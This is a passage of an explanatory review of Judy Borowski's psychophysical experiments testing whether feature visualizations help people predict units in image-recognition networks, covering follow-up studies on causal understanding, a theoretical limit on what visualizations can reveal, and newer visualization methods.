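# Judy Borowski's psychophysical tests of interpretability methods and their influence

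## Why test an interpretability method on people?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. One of its best-known methods is feature visualization, which produces a synthetic image meant to show what a single component of an image-recognition network responds to. As a doctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen, Judy Borowski led two projects published in 2021 that tested this method on human participants. The tests came from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgments depend on stimuli.

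If an explanation helps people understand a network, people who see it should predict the network's behavior better than people who see a simple alternative. The tests measure this difference in prediction, not how convincing the explanation looks. For a synthetic image, the obvious alternative is an ordinary photograph that also activates the same component of the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and found that the photographs helped people more. The result surprised them because the case for synthetic images rested on an advantage that photographs supposedly lacked.

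### How feature visualization works

Most of this work uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. It is a convolutional network, so each layer slides many small filters across the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with one number for every position in the image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use "unit" to mean one channel averaged over all its positions. A unit therefore outputs a single number for each image, called its activation, and a higher number means a stronger response.

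Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to make a picture of what a unit responds to. The process starts from random noise. Because the network is differentiable, a researcher can compute for every pixel whether a slight change would raise the unit's activation, and by how much. The procedure then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, the plainest version of one step is

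$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla a(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient ascent. The images in the 2017 article took 2,560 such steps, with a more refined update rule.

Without constraints, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network nonetheless responds strongly. Such images are much like adversarial examples, which are altered to make a classifier go wrong while looking normal to a person. To get a legible image, researchers add regularization, meaning constraints that push the image towards natural structure. Some penalize fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The strongest kind uses a second model, trained on real photographs, to restrict the search to realistic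 images. The 2017 article mostly relied on random movements (shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, small changes of scale), together with a way of encoding the image that reduces fine patterns. To produce several images of the same unit, its method adds a "diversity term" that favors images that differ from one another.

Regularization also raises doubts about faithfulness. The finished image must both excite the unit and look natural, and a viewer cannot tell which requirement led to a given detail. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge this problem for the strongest regularizers and note that blurring removes genuine edges along with the noise. Borowski and colleagues also pointed out that authors tend to hand-pick the images they publish, that a network might depend on features people cannot perceive, and that a picture of the most extreme response may leave out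 whatever brings the unit to, say, 70 percent of its maximum.

The optimal input for a unit can look very different from the inputs it typically responds to. Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a unit that responds to static, the random speckle of an untuned television. A method that searches for the single "optimal" input may return a plain gray square, because gray is the center of the distribution from which the speckle comes, but almost no actual sample of static looks like a gray square.

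### The claims for optimized images

A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur, a snout and perhaps a lawn, and these tend to occur together, so a viewer cannot easily tell which of them excites a unit. An optimized image starts from noise, and structure appears in it because that structure raised the unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore claimed that optimization separates the causes of a unit's behavior from things that merely correlate with those causes.

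One of their own examples shows why the idea is appealing and why it needs care. A single optimized image for a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 made the unit look like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When they turned on the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, so they revised their reading to fur texture. They then checked photographs that excite the unit, which broadly fit the new reading and included a spoon whose color and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

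The article's authors wrote that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Optimization usually gives one extreme image, which may show only one facet of what a unit responds to, whereas a collection of photographs lets a researcher see the whole range from weak to strong activation. Some units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things; one responds to cats, foxes and cars.

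Three years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more ambitious research program on "circuits", which tries to reverse-engineer a network by tracing the weighted connections between its parts. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, which researchers can rigorously study and understand. The second was that researchers can also rigorously study and understand the circuits joining these features. The third was that similar features and circuits recur across different networks, though they acknowledged having only anecdotal evidence for this.

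Their main exhibit was a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves. They gave seven arguments for that reading, and feature visualization is only one of them:

- Optimizing an image for these units reliably produces curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves in the expected orientation.
- Artificial drawings of curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
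- As a photograph rotates, one detector's activation falls and that of the detector for the next orientation rises.
- The weights leading into the units amount to a readable procedure for finding curves.
- Later units that draw on them detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own account of the procedure, the result behaved much like the original.

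Olah and colleagues concede that these checks could still have missed a rare second kind of stimulus. But their evidence is broad, and most of it would survive a bad result for feature visualization. Such a result would do more damage to claims about units with less evidence. Olah and colleagues say that some of the checks become laborious for higher-level features such as dog heads, and for these they call visualizations plus photographs "already quite a strong argument". They expected the checks on weights to remain easy.

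They also had reservations about judging interpretability research by experiments on users. They thought the question should be whether researchers are learning true statements about the network, whereas benchmarks and user studies tend to measure whether a method is useful. They preferred the standard of natural science, in which researchers make an empirical claim about a small part of the network and then try to refute it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

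### The demand for tests that can fail

Seven months after *Zoom In*, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) appealed to the same standard and found that much of the field fell short of it. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos give "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, because nobody can say what we would observe if it were false. A strong version predicts that removing units selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective those units are. It also states a rival hypothesis, that the information is spread across many units.

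They singled out the "seductive allure of visualization", meaning that a vivid picture makes people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not the picture is faithful. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, were an earlier example of this problem. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that several popular kinds of saliency map hardly changed when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. The maps looked sensible largely because they traced edges, which look important to people anyway.

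Leavitt and Morcos list Olah's articles among the work that makes claims from visualization or qualitative properties alone. That description fits the 2017 article better than the seven-part case for curve detectors. They also raise a deeper objection that no experiment on viewers can answer. They had trained networks to discourage units from specializing in particular classes of image, and found that the networks performed about as well or even better. If so, someone might understand one unit perfectly and still know little about the network.

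Their standard is still used. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal and mechanistic methods now come closer to meeting it. The paper rates these methods' hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable, but says the methods still lack stable causal units and clear criteria for success or failure.

Leavitt and Morcos recommended, among other things, running controlled experiments to find out whether methods meant to inform humans actually do so. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had already described a suitable task, forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They objected that the field evaluated explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and they ranked the alternatives by how demanding they are. The most demanding tests explanations with real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses.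 The least demanding uses no people and scores a formal proxy, such as a model's sparsity. In between are simplified tasks for ordinary participants. These include forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, the person must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

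Forward simulation measures how well an explanation helps people predict what a network does. Participants can find an explanation beautiful and still score at chance. The test also partly answers the complaint in *Zoom In* about usefulness and truth, because the network's actual behavior determines whether a prediction is right. However, a true explanation could be too hard for participants to apply. But a feature visualization is made for people to look at, and an accurate one is of little use to viewers who cannot get the information out of it. Replacing the viewers with a formula is also risky. Borowski and colleagues cite 2019 work by Biessmann and Refiano in which quality scores computed without human judgment did not match the rankings obtained from people.

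Borowski and colleagues tabulated fourteen earlier studies that tested explanations on people. The results were mixed, and every study concerned a model's final decision. In one, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict how models would classify movie reviews and rows of tabular data. They kept the explained examples apart from the test examples because some explanations give away the model's answer. Participants can also guess some final decisions without the explanation, since someone who recognizes a dog can guess that a good classifier will answer "dog". Intermediate units have no such label to guess. Nobody had yet tested whether people could predict the activations of these units, which feature visualizations are meant to explain.

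### Borowski's route to the experiments

Borowski came to the question from comparisons of human and machine vision. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2020), on which she and Christina Funke were joint first authors, provides a checklist for such studies: isolate the property under study, align the conditions for both systems, distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient, test whether a finding generalizes, and resist human bias.

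Their first case study shows what they meant by human bias. The task was to tell whether an image contained a closed outline or only open lines. People are thought to solve it by following the whole line. They got about 88 percent right, and a standard network, ResNet-50, reached 99.95 percent after training on the task. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance in several of the tests where the researchers changed the thickness or color of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned what a closed shape is, as a person might assume. The researchers then trained a network that could use only patches 33 pixels on a side. It still got close to 90 percent, because a short line segment with a loose end nearly always belonged to an open outline. Further tests suggested that ResNet-50 did not rely heavily on that clue either, so its actual strategy remained unknown. A person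 looking at a synthetic image that resembles a dog's head could make a similar mistake and attribute a human concept to the network because the picture evokes it.

Borowski's doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), combines this paper with the two on feature visualization. She concludes that testing widespread intuitions about explanation methods quantitatively can give a realistic picture of the methods' benefits, and that a claim has to match the experiment behind it.

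According to the contribution statements, Wieland Brendel, one of the senior authors, first proposed investigating whether humans can predict a network's activations. Borowski, Brendel, Matthias Bethge and Thomas Wallis then connected that question to how interpretable feature visualizations are. Borowski led the project, designed the experiments with Roland Zimmermann and Judith Schepers, and ran them with Schepers's help. The follow-up on causal understanding grew out of comments from reviewers and audiences. Wallis had the first idea for how to test it, Borowski again led the project, and Zimmermann led the implementation. Zimmermann and colleagues report that a coin flip decided whether Borowski or Zimmermann would be listed first.

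## Do feature visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to?

Borowski's team turned forward simulation into a task about a single unit of InceptionV1. Each trial showed two photographs, the query images, in the middle of a screen. One activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. Nine reference images to their right activated the unit strongly, and nine to their left activated it weakly. The participant had to decide which query image also activated the unit strongly. Each query image had buttons numbered from 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident"), so a single click recorded both the choice and the participant's confidence in it. Participants could take as long as they liked, and a green box marked the correct image after each answer.

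The task required no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the images on the right were "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favorite. On their project page, they simplified the question to which image in the center is more similar to those on the right.

### The design of the first study

The conditions differed in the type of reference image, and each participant saw new query images for a unit in each condition. The synthetic condition used feature visualizations made with the 2017 method and its published settings. The weakly activating images came from running the same optimization in the opposite direction. The natural condition used photographs from ImageNet. A third condition had no references, to measure how well people do with the query images alone.

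The team chose photographs for each unit by ranking 50,000 ImageNet images by how strongly they activated it, then drawing from both ends of the ranking. The strongly activating query image came from ranks 91 to 110 and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. Different participants saw different photographs, so the results do not depend on a few particular photographs.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units from nine layers. The team drew 36 of these units at random and hand-picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. Seven of those nine came from a selection in the 2017 article's appendix. Every participant completed all three conditions. The second experiment compared ways of presenting the reference images, using 80 units and 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people). Both experiments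 included catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so they were evidently paying attention.

### Photographs helped more

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials (the margin is two standard errors) when they had synthetic references, which were feature visualizations. Without references they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the visualizations did help. Natural references, which were photographs, helped more. With these, participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2 percent of trials, making fewer than half as many errors. They also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident in them.

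The gap was wider in the second experiment. It was also wide when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task online with 260 crowdworkers and nine of the original units, as a check before their own study.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab experiment, 10 participants | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second lab experiment, 23 participants | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
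| Second lab experiment, 23 participants | one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repetition, 260 participants | as in the first experiment | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Testing people with a single reference image matters because publications often print just one optimized image per unit. Adding more images, or weakly activating ones, tended to help with both optimized images and photographs, but it helped more with photographs.

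Borowski's team expected experts to do better than lay people but found no significant difference. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for either type of reference image alone. The team did find a small effect when they pooled the two types. This suggests that hand-picking units makes the method look only slightly better, though nine units is a small sample.

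Participants answered more accurately with photographs than with synthetic images in most layers, but not for every unit. For one unit, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references and nine did with photographs. For another it was the reverse. Ten answers per unit are noisy data, so these cases are weak evidence by themselves. Borowski and colleagues thought the images in both low-scoring sets were too diverse for viewers to see what they had in common. Units were easy when the references showed clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs on one side and humans on the other.

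Participants disagreed about how much sense the visualizations made. In separate trials, they rated on a slider from −100 to +100 how intuitively a unit's synthetic images explained its natural exemplars. The ratings varied greatly and averaged near neutral, even though the three units in these trials came from the hand-picked selection, which should have favored high ratings. When participants in the second experiment rated the units again at the end, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three. A few people called the synthetic images exhausting to understand.

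It is also unclear how participants reached their answers. They mentioned colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and a few said they sometimes ruled out the weakly activating image. Borowski and colleagues say that participants' correct choices often surprised them and that they cannot explain those choices.

### Did photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images were photographs in every condition, so natural reference images resembled them in ways that synthetic ones could not. A participant might match a photo of a beach to other beach photos without knowing which part of the scene activates the unit.

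Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. Second, proponents of feature visualization had argued that the method shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because it doesn't rely on natural images. If so, the extra precision should have helped participants, but it did not.

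These replies justify the choice of query images but don't explain why photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. Participants may have understood the unit better from photographs, or they may just have found it easier to compare photographs with other photographs. The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The team tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization early, once an image matched the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

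The scores also come from a best-case test. Borowski's team wanted to measure the most the images could help, so they used query images from opposite extremes of activation, gave plenty of references and told participants the right answer after every trial. They warn that the benefit of synthetic images may not carry over to query images with less extreme activations. Later experiments tried such images. The team tested one visualization method on one network and did not tune its settings to individual layers.

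In their conference talk, Borowski and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the result that interpretability methods in general should improve on the baseline of natural images.

### Testing causal understanding

A participant can recognize another strongly activating photograph without knowing what causes the activation. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, people shown photographs of whole dogs will still choose the right query image. The first study therefore did not test the claim that optimized images separate causes from correlates. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the second study to test this claim, and they thank Chris Olah among the commenters who prompted the study.

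They reasoned that someone who knows the cause of an effect can predict what happens when the cause changes. Their task simplifies counterfactual simulation by having participants choose between two changes to an image instead of devising one.

In each trial, participants saw up to nine reference images on the left. A photograph that strongly activated the unit appeared on the right, with two copies underneath. A square covered about a sixth of each copy and was filled with the average color of the pixels it hid. The researchers had computed the unit's activation for every possible position of the square. In one copy they put the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. The participant had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, this should be the copy in which the head is still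 visible.

This design also weakens the objection about natural queries. Both options are copies of the same photograph, so a general resemblance between the scene and the references does not favor either.

There were five reference conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations.
- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four feature visualizations, since researchers often look at both together.
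- **Blurred:** the same photographs as in the natural condition, blurred everywhere except in the patch that activated the unit most.
- **None:** no reference images.

The study drew on 323 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues analyzed data from 50 workers per condition, all of whom had passed five checks set in advance, such as spending a minimum time on the instructions. Each worker saw one condition and answered 18 main trials, each testing a different unit from the first study. Borowski and Zimmermann also completed all five conditions themselves to show roughly how well engaged experts could do.

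Workers answered 68 ± 4 percent of trials correctly with synthetic references and 60 ± 3 percent with none. They scored 66 or 67 percent with natural, mixed and blurred references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Combining photographs with feature visualizations brought no extra benefit, nor did blurring the less important parts of the photographs. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers.

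Participants who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, so people can often guess which square lowers the unit's activation more. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the scores of simple strategies that don't use the references. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden would give 63 percent, and so would choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer region, such as a stretch of blue sky. Participants who saw reference images did only three to five points better.

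The main-object strategy may do better than 63 percent. That figure is the average score of three of the researchers, who each judged which square hid more of the main object. Where a judge saw no clear object, the calculation used a random choice. With a majority vote instead, the strategy reached 70 ± 2 percent, slightly above the workers' average with any kind of reference. The comparison is not quite fair, because a vote among three people has an edge over individual workers, but it suggests that the references added little.

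The workers seem to have taken the task seriously, so carelessness may not explain the similar scores in every condition. When the first study was repeated online, workers on the same platform showed a gap of 19 points between natural and synthetic references. In the new task, workers spent longer on trials with references and agreed with one another more than chance would predict, although the agreement was modest and relatively low among those who saw synthetic images.

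The study found no significant difference between the conditions, but with margins of three or four points, it could have missed a small advantage for feature visualizations. If the visualizations isolated causes as clearly as their proponents believed, the study should have found a larger advantage.

### What square occlusions can measure

A square of fixed size can test whether people know roughly where in a photograph the important feature lies, but it cannot match the feature's outline. A square that hides a dog's eye will often hide much of the face too, so a participant who thinks the unit responds to faces may give the same answer as one who knows that it responds to eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues use this distinction between an eye and a whole face to illustrate what feature visualizations supposedly make clear, but their test is often too coarse to show whether participants can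 make it. The square also cannot separate color from shape or texture in the same place.

The difference in activation between the two copies also varied widely across trials and was small in some of them. People tended to do better when it was larger. The covered images seem to have remained fairly normal inputs for the network, since its top five predictions for the covered image overlapped with those for the original in 97.8 percent of cases.

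Photographs no longer helped people more than feature visualizations did once the two options came from the same picture, so general resemblance may explain part of the photographs' advantage in the first study. But the second task was also much harder, and real differences between the references are less likely to show when everyone scores in the sixties.

Brendel's research group, on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, sums up both studies by saying that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than simple baselines. This is right if the baseline is a set of photographs. Compared with no reference images, synthetic images helped in both studies, by about 30 points in the first and 8 in the second.

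Thomas Klein, a doctoral student working with Brendel, later wrote *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) with him and Wichmann. The paper compares feature visualizations to receptive fields, which neuroscientists measure to describe what a cell in the visual system responds to. If the comparison holds, people should be able to tell which natural exemplars belong to which visualization. Participants therefore had to match five sets of natural exemplars, a task meant to set an upper bound on how interpretable feature visualizations make a unit. Even under these conditions, the images did not explain the units sufficiently.

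## Do feature visualizations show how a network processes ordinary images?

When people fail a test like Borowski's or Klein's, the picture may be misleading, or they may have misread an accurate one. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) avoided this ambiguity by using no participants. It examined what a network does with a feature visualization and what anyone could infer from one in principle. Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel had worked on both 2021 studies, and their co-author Been Kim had helped develop the 2018 test of saliency maps.

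They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Such sabotage is probably rare, so it matters more whether visualizations also mislead in networks that no one has altered.

### Comparing visualizations with photographs inside the network

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate many of the same units in a network. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualized units in the last layer, which has one unit for each ImageNet class, because it is clear what these units should respond to.

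Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each. They fed these and a sample of photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. For each pair of images, they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, which is high when the same parts of a layer respond most strongly to both images. Averaging over pairs gave three numbers per layer: the similarity between photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), between photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and between a class's visualizations and its photographs ($s_{\text{vis}}$). The score places the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

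$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A cat visualization scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored near 0, and two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low scores extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. This is more concerning than low scores in the earliest layers, which would be harmless because a picture can have unnatural colors and textures and still show the right object. The scores rose in the last third of the network, but this is weak reassurance because the optimization pushes the image to activate a unit at the end, so some similarity close to that unit is likely however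 the earlier layers process the image.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report further evidence from another network, ResNet-50. They made class visualizations with a version of the 2017 method, and the network assigned only 21 percent of them to the intended class.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recomputed the scale with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. If unfamiliarity were the explanation, the network should also process two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object very differently. Except in the last few layers, it processed them much more similarly than it processed a visualization and a photograph. An ordinary change of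 dataset therefore does not produce such low scores, though visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs even more than NINCO does.

The check compares activations position by position, so a visualization that repeats a cat's face all over the frame could score lower just because of its layout, although photographs of cats vary in layout too. A high score also doesn't prove that a visualization is reliable. Strongly activating photographs pass automatically because they are photographs, and a realistic visualization can pass and still mislead viewers. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass, and the "cow" unit has learned to respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but viewers would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

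Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this difference in processing may explain why photographs helped people more in the 2021 studies. That could be true of Borowski's first study, but they checked only last-layer units, whereas Borowski tested intermediate ones. The explanation doesn't apply to the second study, which used occluded photographs and found no significant advantage for photographs.

### What a function's extremes leave undetermined

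To see whether a better version of feature visualization could fix the problem, suppose the search for a unit's most and least activating images works perfectly. A user then knows which images give the unit its minimum and maximum activation, and what those activations are. The user now wants to predict the unit's activation for another image.

Guessing the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of reading the visualization can guarantee anything better unless the user knows more about the function. Whatever method the user adopts, and whatever the function $f$, there is a function $f'$ with the same visualization for which the prediction $\hat{f}$ goes wrong somewhere by at least half the range:

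$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \hat{f}(x) \right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A small example shows why. Let the "image" be a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and take two units:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2x - 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

For both units, the visualization shows a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = \tfrac12$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so the user cannot tell whether the activation there is closer to the minimum or the maximum. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in either case, and any other guess is off by more for one of the two. The argument does not depend on the flat stretch where each function stays at an extreme value. Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make each extreme unique and leave almost the same gap.

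Both functions consist of straight pieces and never fall as $x$ rises, so knowing that a unit has these properties would not help the user. Knowing that the function comes from a neural network would not help either, because a large enough network can reproduce both functions exactly.

Only very simple functions are completely exempt from the result, such as constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input, since two points determine a line. With two inputs, the minimum and maximum may not determine even a straight-line function. For example, $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

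The limitation is weaker for two other kinds of function. For convex functions, which never bend downward, the unavoidable error shrinks to a quarter of the range, but the user still cannot reliably tell which extreme a value is closer to. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function changes can help the user tell, if the limit is low enough. In the example with one input, a user who knew that the slope never exceeds 1 could rule out both $f_1$ and $f_2$, leaving only the straight line from 0 to 1. However, a unit in InceptionV1 depends on about 150,000 pixel values, and adversarial examples suggest that activations can change very steeply.

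A set of strongly activating photographs does not determine a unit's behavior either, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect photographs to help people more than synthetic images do.

### Why people could still predict activations

Borowski's participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with feature visualizations, which seems to conflict with a proof that nobody can guarantee good predictions from such images. Geirhos and colleagues answer that a person's way of reading visualizations may happen to suit the units in the experiment. For every function that this approach suits, there is another with the same visualization that it doesn't suit, and viewers have no known way to tell in advance which kind they have. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that Borowski's task was easier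 than the one in the theorem, because the query images came from the two extremes of activation.

The example with one input shows that a forced choice between two inputs can be much easier than predicting a unit's activation. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ disagree completely at $x = \tfrac12$, but neither ever falls as $x$ rises. Someone who assumed that activation never falls as $x$ rises could always pick the more strongly activating input without being able to say how strongly either one activates the unit. Real units need not follow this pattern, and other functions with the same extremes would reverse the order of some inputs.

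The answer removes the contradiction, but it doesn't establish how often the bad cases occur. The theorem is a worst-case result about all the functions a network could compute, whereas Borowski's participants saw visualizations of units from a trained network, most of which the team had drawn at random. Their scores are good evidence that, for InceptionV1 and extreme query images, people interpret the visualizations correctly far more often than not, but they don't guarantee that any particular unit's visualization will be informative. The scores are also compatible with the sanity check, because a visualization can help a viewer recognize strongly activating photographs even if the network processes the visualization in an unusual way.

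Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are mostly benign in this sense. They argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. This makes bad cases possible but not necessarily common. To find out how common they are, researchers would have to know which functions training tends to produce from realistic data, and the authors say this would mean solving very large open problems in learning theory.

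They tested one prediction of their theory, that simpler units should be easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from strongly activating photographs, ran the optimization, and measured how sharply its direction changed from step to step. Units for which the direction changed less at the start tended to have higher interpretability scores in a later experiment with human participants (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship was weaker when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relationship. They call the evidence preliminary.

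### Have newer methods passed these tests?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and combining them with other evidence such as photographs. They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the sanity check on it. They see two long-term options: giving up activation maximization, or building networks whose units behave more simply.

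*Feature Accentuation* (2024) was an early reply that included the check. Its method starts the optimization from a photograph instead of noise and penalizes changes that move the activations in a chosen layer away from the photograph's. Conventional visualizations failed the check again, while the new images resembled photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled one another. The starting photograph and the penalty give the method a built-in advantage on this check. Its success still depended on the strength of the penalty. A very strong penalty kept activations in early layers close to those of natural images but made activations in later layers less similar.

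*Feature Accentuation* also tested people on a hard version of the forced choice, using images that activate a unit strongly but differ from its top photographs. Participants were right 50.3 percent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 percent with top photographs and 58.4 percent with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant benefit (p = 0.021), but accentuated images beat photographs by only 2.5 points, and each average has a standard error of about 5 points. For 17 of the units, people did best with no explanation.

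VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real images, rather than maximizing activation. For an intermediate unit, the real images are patches of photographs that activate it strongly, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. This objective is close to what the sanity check measures, but Görgün and colleagues do not report running the check.

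The VITAL study repeated the 2021 occlusion task with 42 people and nine intermediate units of ResNet-50. Participants were right in 95 percent of trials with VITAL's images, 87 percent with a version of the 2017 method, and 89 percent with MACO, a 2023 method that keeps part of the image's frequency content fixed at values typical of photographs. Workers in 2021 scored only 68 percent with conventional visualizations, so the new version of the task was probably easier or its participants more attentive. The study reports no scores for people who saw photographs or no reference images, so it shows that participants did better with VITAL than with the other synthetic images, but not whether VITAL beats the baseline that Borowski recommended. A comparison with photographs would be especially useful because VITAL constructs its images from them.

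In a separate study, 58 people also preferred VITAL's images. In one part, they rated how well a visualization matched photographs that strongly activate the unit. This task favors VITAL, which is designed to imitate such photographs.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, share Huszár's objection that the optimal input can be unlike typical ones. They use a diffusion model, a generator trained on real images, to produce images that are plausible and strongly activating. They tested this method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a variant of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as many rarely active features, each meant to represent one concept. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images for 100 features from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, without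 knowing which method had made the images. The people's average rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

The raters also agreed more closely in their written descriptions of the new images. But they didn't have to predict which other images would activate the feature, so a clear picture of the wrong concept could have received the highest score. This is a concern because the diffusion model can add plausible details unrelated to the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on natural images may favor realistic-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model.

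## Are newer vision models easier to understand, and does the test measure understanding?

Most of the studies so far kept the network the same and compared ways of explaining it. Borowski's task can also be used to compare networks, by keeping the type of explanation fixed and seeing whether people's scores change from one network to another. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used it this way on nine image classifiers.

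They had two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on the same features. Larger models also have more units, so fewer features have to share them. This sharing, called superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has units, and is a common explanation for polysemantic units.

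### Comparing nine models

The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had first trained on 400 million captioned images, whereas ImageNet has about one million photographs. Another had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which earlier work suggested would improve its feature visualizations. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model for the main comparison, and 30 people judged each unit. In total, they collected over 130,000 responses from crowdworkers on 767 units and analyzed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

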